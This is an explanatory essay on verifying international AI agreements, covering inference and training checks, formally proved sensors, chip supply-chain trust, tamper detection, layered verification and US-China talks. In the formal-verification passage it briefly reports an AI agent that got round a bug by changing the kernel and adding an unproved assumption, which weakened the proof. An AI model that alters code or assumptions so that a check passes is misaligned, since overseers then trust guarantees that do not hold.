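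Dean and Larsen still have a good reason to include research as well as large training runs. Lifland warns that if companies postpone a run but keep improving their methods, unused progress builds up. Capabilities could then jump when training resumes, and rivals might steal the new methods in the meantime.

### Halt training or limit it?

Researchers disagree about whether to focus on tools for verifying a halt to training or tools for verifying limits on it. Lui (2026) distinguishes the two approaches in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Inference-only verification tries to show that chips are running only permitted models, which would support a global pause on training. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on the number of operations. It is probably harder, but it lets some training continue.

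The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. In the plan's version with a US-China agreement, auditors from each country monitor the other's declared data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that China's declared data centres contained at least 98.5% of its chips, and the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. That is shorter than the Policy Lab's 36 months for proofs of training.

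Inference is easier to verify than training, which is one reason to start with it. The verifier can approve a fixed list of models and check whether they produced a sample of the outputs. Training creates new weights at every step, so there is far more to check. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inference-only verification would make a pause less disruptive by letting the data centres reopen to serve customers.

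*Notes on software based compute usage verification* doubts that verification requires advanced cryptography. The post suggests putting the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would together set up each chip to run an approved model. This is simpler than a cryptographic proof, but it would be hard to do with existing data centres in the US and China.

Lui objects to putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she doesn't claim that it is useless or that researchers should go straight to training verification. Her objection seems strongest if governments don't want a complete halt. Amodei has rejected one, and Pachocki's limits would allow some training to continue. If governments agreed to similar limits and the only working tools were for inference, they would have no good way to enforce them.

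The boundary between training and inference is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, which is inference, and the developer then uses them to train it. A data centre that ran only approved models could still produce training material for another site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* expects that checking only the total training compute, or how compute is split between training and inference, will not be enough.

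Some of the work would be useful whichever agreement governments chose. Amodo notes that some verification tools can check several rules, while others work for only one. Network taps and reproducible arithmetic would help check either inference or training. But frequent memory wipes would be of little use in a data centre where the agreement allowed training, because they would stop the permitted training too.

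## How can the verification equipment itself be trusted?

Taps, sensors and sealed computers have to sit in or beside the developer's data centre, and both sides have reason to distrust them. For example, the sealed power sensor is supposed to report only alarms, but the developer fears that it also records secrets and hides them among the alarms. The verifier fears that the developer, who has constant physical access to the sensor, will alter it so that it never raises an alarm.

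Measures that reassure one side can alarm the other. The developer would like to take the sensor apart before installing it, but the verifier then can't be sure of getting the same sensor back. If the developer builds the sensor, the verifier has the same doubt from the start. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants repeatedly said that verification methods need strong guarantees of security and confidentiality before anyone will adopt them, especially between countries. Three talks covered ways to provide these guarantees.

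### Proving what a program can send

Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who works on proofs about software and hardware, discussed how making formal verification easier could eliminate many vulnerabilities in both. Formal verification needs a specification of what a program must do, an implementation (the program itself), and a proof that the implementation meets the specification.

Take a sensor with the specification "send at most 3,600 bits in each clock hour". Its program could work like this:

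1. At the start of each hour, set a counter called *sent* to 0.
2. When a 32-bit reading is ready, check whether *sent* + 32 is at most 3,600.
3. If it is, send the reading and add 32 to *sent*. Otherwise, discard the reading.

The proof shows that *sent* always equals the number of bits sent that hour and never exceeds 3,600. This is true at the start of the hour, when both are 0. It stays true after each reading, because the program sends a reading only if the new total is within the limit. The proof therefore covers every possible sequence of readings, not just those that someone tested.

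Proofs about real programs are far longer. As with FlashProve's Lean proofs, a computer program checks every step. This helps with the two-sided problem because the developer can run the checker too, so the developer doesn't have to trust the verifier who wrote the proof.

The example program sends at most 112 readings an hour, or 3,584 bits. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into eight readings, so the developer would also want a specification that restricts what the readings can contain.

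### Twenty person-years, then 102 days

Such proofs took too much work for most projects before AI could help. The best-known exception is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs separate from one another. seL4's developers finished the first proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Fonseca points out in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that earlier projects usually verified only a small core or a simplified model of the software.

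Dalal writes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that even experts often spend ten times as long putting a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check as writing it by hand. Dalal's team at Succinct, a cryptography company, did this for thirty pages of new arguments with Claude's help. The work took people one to two times as long as writing the paper had, and uncovered a technical error in one of the paper's claims.

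The closest recent comparison with seL4 is a proof of xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that the work took 102 days, including building the framework. AI agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof. The researchers designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of the paper.

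Their main theorem concerns what a user sees. If the user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a list of permitted errors. The proof had to cover eight processor cores working at once, power failures and the disk. They found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program, several of which could crash the system. Two people working for 102 days is far less labour than 20 person-years, though the comparison isn't exact because the two kernels and their theorems differ.

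In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) extended the approach to 123 widely used open-source libraries. Nicholas Carlini, a listed AViD speaker, was among its authors, and the company Theorem collaborated. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see if it crashes. The team turned these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed.

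The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody could read them all, but that isn't necessary because the checker verifies them.

Both projects verified the compiled machine code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. But any change to the source can alter the whole compiled program. After each change to xv6, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours, which suggests that a verifier could update a sensor's software without redoing the proofs from scratch.

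Both also used RISC-V, an open processor standard that is uncommon in data centres. A sensor's designers could choose a RISC-V chip, but a computer that reruns a developer's work may need an ordinary x86 processor. For x86, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what is probably the first published proof of how an entire Linux program behaves when it runs.

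AI can also help check circuit designs. Harmonic's *Aristotle* writes proofs about programs written in C and circuits described in Verilog. In a chip design from the company Tensordyne, it found bugs that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles.

### What a proof leaves open

The sensor's specification limits how much the program can send in each clock hour, but not in every 60-minute period. The program could send 112 readings just before three o'clock and another 112 just after, a total of 7,168 bits within seconds, and still obey the limit. If the developer meant "in any 60 minutes", the proof is correct but doesn't show that the program meets the intended limit.

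A dishonest programmer could also hide information in the timing of the messages. If each of the 112 readings can be sent in any second of the hour, the choice of seconds can carry roughly 700 more bits. Sending the readings at fixed times would close this channel, but only if someone thinks to specify it.

Real projects have had similar problems. Late in the xv6 work, the researchers found that their crash-recovery theorem was worthless because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk each time. An agent had recorded this in a long project document, but according to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, nobody had read all of it. Another agent worked around a bug without realizing it was there, by changing the kernel and adding an unproved assumption.

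Dalal never caught Claude adding assumptions like this, but did find mistakes in its definitions. For example, Claude sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists". "For every lock, there is a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "There is a key that opens every lock", and the difference is easy to miss in a page of symbols. Claude also defined cheaters who knew less than real cheaters would, which made the system look safer than it was. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and leave only the proofs to AI.

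Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. Both sides therefore have to read the verification equipment's specification closely, and each should suspect the other of leaving a gap on purpose. This is manageable for a simple sensor, but for a full cryptographic protocol, Dalal says, it can mean checking a thousand lines of Lean.

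A proof may also omit the property that matters most to the developer, that one program can't leak data to another. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove this for xv6. A rerunning machine needs this guarantee if it handles the developer's weights and the verifier's software together. seL4's developers later proved a version of it.

A theorem can also protect the verifier without protecting the developer. The Ethereum Foundation discusses a verified part of SP1, a system that makes zero-knowledge proofs about programs. The theorem shows that if SP1's equations hold, the program ran correctly, but not that the equations hold whenever a program runs correctly, so an honest developer might be unable to prove that its program did.

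Even a good specification can fail if the hardware differs from the model in the proof. The sensor's proof assumes that *sent* can hold any number. On a chip with an 8-bit counter, which can't hold 256, *sent* would go from 224 back to 0. It would never get near 3,600, so the sensor could transmit without limit.

A poor model can also cause false alarms. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Junior, 2026) checked 123 industrial control programs for numbers too large for a 16-bit chip. The checker wrongly flagged 54 because it considered sensor readings that the hardware could never produce. Adding the hardware's limits to the model eliminated all 54 false alarms.

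The xv6 proof relied on the official RISC-V model, which had a bug. The model allowed one processor core to accidentally restore another core's access to memory just after the system had withdrawn that access. The researchers reported the error and compared their corrected model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. These tests are reassuring, but such models leave out the chip's radio emissions and the current it draws, both of which can reveal secrets. The tests also can't show that the chip inside a particular sensor is the one its designer intended.

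### From design to delivered chip

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) identifies two assumptions behind today's protected chips: the design is as secure as the company claims, and the factory built the chip to that design. Quintus Kilbourn's AViD talk covered why such assumptions are hard to check and how to develop open hardware that outsiders could inspect. His employer, Flashbots, works on cryptocurrency infrastructure and goes through the chip supply chain in *ZTEE*.

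Designers write code that describes the chip's logic. Software turns this code into a list of connected components and then into a layout, a stack of detailed images that the factory prints layer by layer. Someone has to give the finished chip a secret signing key, and as many as ten companies may handle the chip during packaging, testing and delivery.

| Step | What could go wrong | What a check can find | What it can miss |
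|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer adds hidden logic | Suspicious logic, if the code is public | Logic in licensed parts that remain secret |
| Fabrication | The factory alters the layout | Even tiny changes, with an electron microscope | Changes in chips that nobody cut open |
| Key generation | Whoever installs the key keeps a copy | Almost nothing, since copying leaves no mark on the chip | The copy |
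| Delivery | Someone swaps the chip or extracts its key | A substitute with a clearly different layout | A near-identical substitute, or a key that someone has already read |
| Attestation | The service vouches for a false key | A key missing from a public list of inspected chips | A false entry in the list |

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip. It might stay inactive until the chip receives one particular 64-bit number, then leak a secret. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it, because trying every 64-bit number at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

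The most reliable way to find a Trojan is to grind the chip away layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. This can reveal even changes to the chemical treatment of individual transistors, but it destroys the chip. A form of X-ray imaging gives very good pictures without damaging the chip, but it needs a machine the size of a building. Flashbots rules this method out because it doesn't scale, though it might be practical for governments that want to check only a few hundred treaty sensors.

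Infrared imaging is much cheaper. The light passes through silicon but not metal, so it shows which parts of a chip have no transistors. It can't show what the transistors do or how the deeper wires connect them. An inspector could notice a large block of extra logic but not a few altered transistors. A circuit that waits for a particular 64-bit number needs more than 400 transistors, and Flashbots thinks that might be enough to see.

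If inspection destroys the chips, the verifier can examine only a sample. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 chips and alters ten. If the verifier picks 100 at random and cuts them open, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 65%. If the factory alters only one, the chance falls to 10%. Flashbots proposes assigning the remaining chips to buyers at random, so the factory can't choose where an altered one ends up. The verifier also needs a way to prove which chip a microscope picture came from, because otherwise it could frame an honest factory.

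Inspecting a chip under a microscope can't reveal whether someone has kept a copy of its signing key. Flashbots therefore rejects the common practice of creating the key outside the chip. The chip could instead generate the key from its own electrical noise, ideally after delivery. It could also derive the key from the tiny manufacturing differences that make every chip unique, which is called a physical unclonable function. Cutting into the chip should disturb those differences and destroy the key.

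### Why few chips are open

An inspector needs a trustworthy layout to check a chip against, because comparing chips with one another will expose one that differs from the rest, but not a Trojan that is in all of them.

Companies rarely publish their layouts. A layout contains building blocks that belong to the factory, which usually keeps them secret, and it may include parts licensed from other companies. Common Criteria, the standard used to evaluate most secure hardware, even rewards designers for keeping their designs confidential.

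The most advanced factory process that Flashbots lists as open has a nominal feature size of 130 nanometres, compared with about 2 for the best closed ones. Using 130 instead of 28 can mean a 20-fold difference in cost and a 5- to 10-fold difference in power use or speed. These differences rule out an open competitor to Nvidia's GPUs but matter much less for a sensor that sends a few thousand bits an hour. FAR.AI suggests open designs for sensors and other key parts, so that developers can see that a device cannot send out more than it should.

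Larger features are also easier to inspect, but they make it easier for an attacker to attach probes. Infrared inspection also conflicts with security because it requires exposing the back of the chip, which rules out some protective coatings.

Some projects publish only part of a design. OpenTitan, for example, lets outsiders read much of its chip's logic but keeps the final layout private so the chip can use a better factory process. Inspectors could examine the private layout and confirm that it matches the public logic, but a rival government would have little reason to believe them if the factory chose them.

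Kilbourn is now trying to build chips that users can check for themselves. Foresight Institute's *Quintus Kilbourn* describes this work, Project Sovereign, as an attempt to remove the need for blind trust in manufacturers or cloud companies.

### Detecting a probe

A sensor that passed every inspection could still be altered after installation. At AViD, Shahin Tajik presented ways to detect such changes from the physical properties of the hardware.

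Every circuit board has a network of metal layers, wires and capacitors that carries power to its chips. The network's impedance, which is its resistance to alternating current, varies with frequency. Attaching a probe, replacing a part or thinning a chip's packaging changes the impedance slightly. Engineers can measure it by sending signals of many frequencies into the network and recording the reflections.

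A simple part of the network behaves like an inductor, *L*, connected to a capacitor, *C*. Its impedance has a peak or dip at the frequency:

1 / (2π√(*LC*))

With an inductance of 0.1 nanohenries and a capacitance of 100 picofarads, the resonant frequency is about 1.59 gigahertz. A probe that adds one picofarad lowers it by about 8 megahertz, or 0.5%. If the capacitor were 1,000 times as large, the same probe would lower the frequency by only 0.0005%. Measuring across a wide range of frequencies therefore helps, because large board components mostly affect low frequencies and small features near the chip affect high ones.

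Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023), in *ImpedanceVerif*, made this measurement with a circuit inside the chip. They used commercial development boards with FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reprogram, so they didn't have to add any hardware. They compared the boards' normal response with the response after various kinds of tampering. The sensor could detect a probe held near the chip without touching it, as well as slight polishing of the chip's package.

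This is very sensitive for a sensor that needs no extra equipment. Mosavirik and colleagues designed it to cover everything from the board to the chip, whereas earlier on-chip sensors worked poorly beyond the chip. However, the sensor has to run for years in a hot, busy building, and temperature and ageing also change the impedance. As with the power sensors, even rare false alarms would add up across thousands of devices. These false alarms might be acceptable if they only called an inspector, but not if they made the device erase its keys.

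The method also needs a reference measurement from an untouched board, which is a problem if the factory may have altered every board. *Parasitic Circus* (Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik, 2024) investigated whether a simulation based on the design files could replace the untouched board. The simulation has to include the small, unintended electrical effects of each component, or it won't match even an untouched board. The need for design files is another argument for open hardware. *There's Waldo* (2025) addresses how to identify, after an alarm, which component someone changed.

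A protective enclosure can detect an intruder before they reach the board. Some enclosures contain a fine mesh of wires, and cutting any wire triggers an alarm. Others fill a metal case with radio waves, whose pattern changes when someone opens the case or pushes in a needle. Enclosures can work very well, but they are expensive and usually need a custom design. They may be affordable for a few sealed verification computers, but probably not for every server in a data centre.

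The verifier can also watch for interruptions in a device's operation. Flashbots suggests asking each device to sign a random number every few minutes or hours. If an attacker took the chip to a laboratory for an afternoon, it would miss some of these requests. However, a power cut would also cause missed requests, and this check would not detect an attack that worked while the chip was running.

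### Can a state defeat all of these?

A government that controls the building can study each defence for as long as it likes. It can buy identical parts, practise on them, and attack the real device only after finding a method that works. Publishing the design would make this practice easier. The cheap attacks on protected processors suggest how weak a single defence can be against someone with physical access.

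FAR.AI accepts that it is difficult to prevent tampering by someone with physical access, but argues that several layers of defence, including tamper detection, would make covert attacks harder. An attacker might have to get through an enclosure, attach a probe without changing the impedance, and finish before the next signing request.

Suppose each of these layers has a 30% chance of catching the attacker. If the chances are independent, the attacker escapes all three with a probability of 0.7³, or 34%, instead of 70% with one layer. If success is worth *R* to the attacker and getting caught costs *C*, an attack with a probability *p* of detection is worthwhile only when:

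(1 − *p*)*R* > *pC*

With one layer, *C* has to be at least 2.3 times *R* to deter the attack. With three, about half of *R* is enough.

The assumption that the layers are independent is optimistic. If the same factory made all three, or one chip reports all the alarms, a single Trojan could disable everything. Using parts from different suppliers would help with this. A state that has practised on copies may also have a much better chance than 70% against each layer. Keys that depend on each chip's unique physical structure would help here, because practising on one chip doesn't reveal another's key.

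## Would the methods together be enough for rivals to rely on?

*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that meaningful assurance will probably require combining methods from hardware, systems, cryptography and external measurement, because each depends on different assumptions about whom to trust and fails in different ways. For example, a government that has extracted a chip's signing key can forge an enclave's reports, but the key doesn't help it falsify a power sensor's readings. A genuine enclave report would show that a developer was serving the wrong model, which the sensor probably wouldn't detect.

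### What a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of violations. If their failures are independent, both will miss a given violation 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If a single weakness causes all the failures, both checks miss the same violations, so together they still miss 20%.

Real combinations probably fall in between. The table's last column assumes that a shared weakness defeats every check in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each check fails independently one time in nine, so each still misses 20% of cases overall.

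| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 10.0% |

With the shared weakness, a third check adds almost nothing, and fixing the weakness would do far more good.

A common chip maker is a weakness of this kind. An auditor might ask for an enclave's signed report on an answer and also run the model again. But if both machines use Nvidia GPUs, a Trojan in Nvidia's design could forge the report and alter the auditor's result to match. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that the prover also convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tries to remove the dependence entirely. Both sides would have to trust only analog parts that they can inspect,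 and everything else would rely on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent checks wrongly flags 5% of honest activity, at least one will raise a false alarm 26% of the time. Acting only when at least two checks flag the same activity would cut this to about 3%. If each check misses 20% of violations, the two-check rule would miss only 0.16% of them, but that again assumes the checks are independent.

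### Six layers

Mauricio Baker wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* with Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks, Miles Brundage and Lennart Heim, and interviewed 18 experts to test the findings. The paper is about AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and it assumes that a state may be determined to hide violations. It divides verification into four tasks:

1. Check that the prover's declarations of how it used its chips are accurate.
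2. Check that the declared models, data and code follow the rules.
3. Rule out large undeclared jobs in known data centres.
4. Rule out hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will look for whichever of the four tasks the verification system does worst. Suppose the system would catch 99% of violations in known data centres but only half of all hidden data centres. The state would build a hidden one, and extra checks on the known ones wouldn't help. Baker and colleagues therefore define a layer as a set of similar methods that together cover all four tasks, so that each of the six layers they propose could in principle work alone.

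One layer is security features inside the AI chips. The chips would sign a record of everything they ran, and might block forbidden work even in a hidden data centre. This would give the clearest view of what the chips were doing, but a rival may have designed or made the chips. Such features also have a mixed security record at best. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclaves and related technology.

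Network taps, another layer, would let the verifier compare the traffic between chips with what the declared work should produce. Tapping every link would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys.

The analog layer combines power sensors with partial reruns. The reruns check the declared work, and the sensors help show whether that work accounts for everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues expected a margin of error. This layer looks weaker than it did in 2025, given Kimpson and colleagues' results on energy use, although power patterns can still reveal training.

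Taps and sensors can't find undeclared data centres. To address these, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, or sealing servers so that they won't run forbidden work. Chips that are already in use would be harder to trace.

The other three layers rely on people. A whistleblower programme would confidentially show employees some of what their employer had declared, so they could recognise false statements. Employees would meet the verifier regularly in person, making it harder for a government to silence them, and might be paid for reporting violations. The programme would cover only violations of the agreement, to limit other leaks.

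Many people work on a large model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the staff who build and maintain the data centres. If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20.

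Interviews might catch employees who don't intend to reveal anything, because a large group would struggle to keep a lie consistent under questioning. The two sides would agree beforehand on a narrow list of topics to protect other secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies form the last layer. They can work without the other side's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them. A country with weak intelligence services might rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But other countries may struggle to judge an accusation if the agency making it won't reveal its sources.

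The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones. To defeat a chip's security features, a state might need engineers to find a flaw, alter the design or open the chips, and any of those engineers could reveal the work. A state might hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies have experience with that, and someone at one of them might report the job.

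The six layers seem less independent than Baker and colleagues suggest when they call them "largely independent". The analysis of taps and sensors would probably depend on the same secure computers. A violation by a small, loyal and closely watched team could escape both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would be harder for spies to discover. Baker and colleagues expect such teams to become more feasible as AI takes over more of the work. They also warn that all three technical layers would fail if developers learned to train a powerful model on thousands of scattered consumer devices, because those layers track AI chips.

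### What remains to be built

Baker and colleagues list eleven technical and infrastructure problems for the three technical layers. For example, researchers need ways to tell from network traffic whether a cluster did only the declared work and to check that a scanned chip matches its published design. Someone also has to design the sensors and tamper-proof server cases and build secure computers that both sides accept. As of early 2025, little or no work had been done on most of these problems. The paper mentions $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for verification devices attached to chips, and a further $2–10 million expected in 2025 for a broader range of hardware.

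Replacing chips would cost far more. If the security features in today's chips turned out to have flaws that nobody could repair, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and sales have grown since.

Taps and sensors can go into existing data centres, which avoids that expense. However, a small margin of error might require a device for every chip, so manufacturers would have to make millions of them. Using one sensor per rack of 32 chips would cut the number from four million to 125,000, but would make it easier to hide a small job.

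Baker and colleagues want researchers to build pilot systems and have expert teams attack them before mass production starts. Some of this work has begun. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR test on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed in a research cluster, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. That could produce much better evidence than the field has had so far, because designers have usually tested their own systems.

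### Cooperation between the United States and China

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve scholars, including Americans and Chinese. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore the possibilities and limits of working together on verification. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Audits and inspections presumably belong to the first, zero-knowledge proofs to the second, and taps, sensors and secure chips to the third.

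Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity. They don't present a system that the two governments could adopt now, and they think practical arrangements will require more research and testing, as well as discussions with officials and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, which seems important because each side has reason to distrust equipment that the other designed alone.

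The US and Chinese governments have started with something much simpler. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng on September 20. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that despite fierce competition and accusations of AI theft, the two sides agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

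A notification system would help in a crisis, but it relies on each government to report its own incidents. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures.

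### Lessons from arms control

Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice in checking a rival without learning all its secrets. Representatives of the inspected country accompany them continuously. The IAEA uses cameras that show signs if someone tampers with them, and its inspectors visit facilities during construction to check that the plans don't leave out a room or a pipe. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. All of these practices could carry over to data centres fairly directly, without new cryptography.

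Rivals have also tested their equipment together. In 1974, Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify the treaty for years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988, each country measured a nuclear test on the other's territory in the Joint Verification Experiment, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Amodo cites this experiment as a model for AI. American and Chinese engineers could, for instance, record the power draw of an agreed training run together, which would also give both sides a reference recording that neither had contaminated.

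Countries without nuclear weapons have also helped. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recalls that in 1996, when a single state could block talks on a complete nuclear test ban, Australia took the draft treaty to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. The article argues that Australia could do something similar for AI because it has no leading AI company to favour and would gain little from stealing a rival's methods. It concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

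The test ban also shows that good monitoring can achieve little without political agreement. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

In other ways AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but nobody has found a signal of AI training that instruments can detect from another country. Satellites can find a large data centre, but finding it reveals little about what its chips are doing. The same chips can switch within a day from serving customers to training a forbidden model. Inspections also put secrets at greater risk, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself.

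Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed to train a given model every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and many more groups could afford to train it. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't hold back a particular capability indefinitely. It can give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others have such systems.

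### Shut data centres down, or start with partial checks?

David (in Somerville) expects that a pause agreed today would mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He thinks that having the technical tools closer to ready would make a treaty less costly and more likely. Closing data centres would indeed be very costly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe AI. A general shutdown would halt those advances but also end that access.

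Others see uses for partial checks now. Amodo wants technical schemes to support established methods such as audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that well-designed systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong also argues that cryptography can already prove things to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data. FlashProve supports the second claim for short answers, but not for long sessions or for the training of a large model.

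*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years, a timeline that roughly matches the estimates from the *AI 2040* plan and the Policy Lab. It distinguishes agreements that countries could check with existing hardware from those that need major investment. Lui discusses whether to verify inference first or work on training as well, and this choice will affect which tools are ready first.

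The two positions mostly concern different agreements. Imperfect checks can deter a company that stands to lose a lot if caught. In the earlier example of companies A and B, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough. A government that fears falling permanently behind will demand much better odds, and no technical method has yet been through the kind of independent attack needed to justify that confidence. For an agreement signed now, inspectors at closed data centres would probably convince that government more than sensors at open ones.

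Partial checks can also make later ones easier. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, and the Lowy Institute suggests designing verification into new ones from the start and running voluntary pilots in working facilities. Installing a tap before a data centre opens should be easier than installing it later, when the work would interrupt customers.

### Political trade-offs

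Baker and colleagues warn that, without restraint, verification could itself expose sensitive information, hinder innovation, and centralise information and power. Chips that refuse forbidden work are the clearest example, because whoever approves the work could also shut down another country's data centres. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, and applying verification only to large-scale computing, which would leave ordinary users and small companies alone. With that second safeguard, however, a small operation could still misuse a powerful model.

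Governments would also have to choose the verifier. A neutral organisation would have less reason to steal secrets, but it would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a great power. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Governments would face a similar choice over how much to publish about the equipment. Their paper favours publishing some checks and keeping others secret, though a rival may refuse to install a device with secret parts.

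When an alarm goes off, the parties need an agreed response. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt in one cluster, or partial penalties. If the violation is real, the parties may have to work out whether a company acted alone or with its government's support. The paper proposes requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations promptly, so that failing to report one would count against them.

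Enforcement is harder still. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action against themselves. So the other side would have to respond on its own by resuming its AI development, imposing sanctions or, at the extreme, attacking the data centre.
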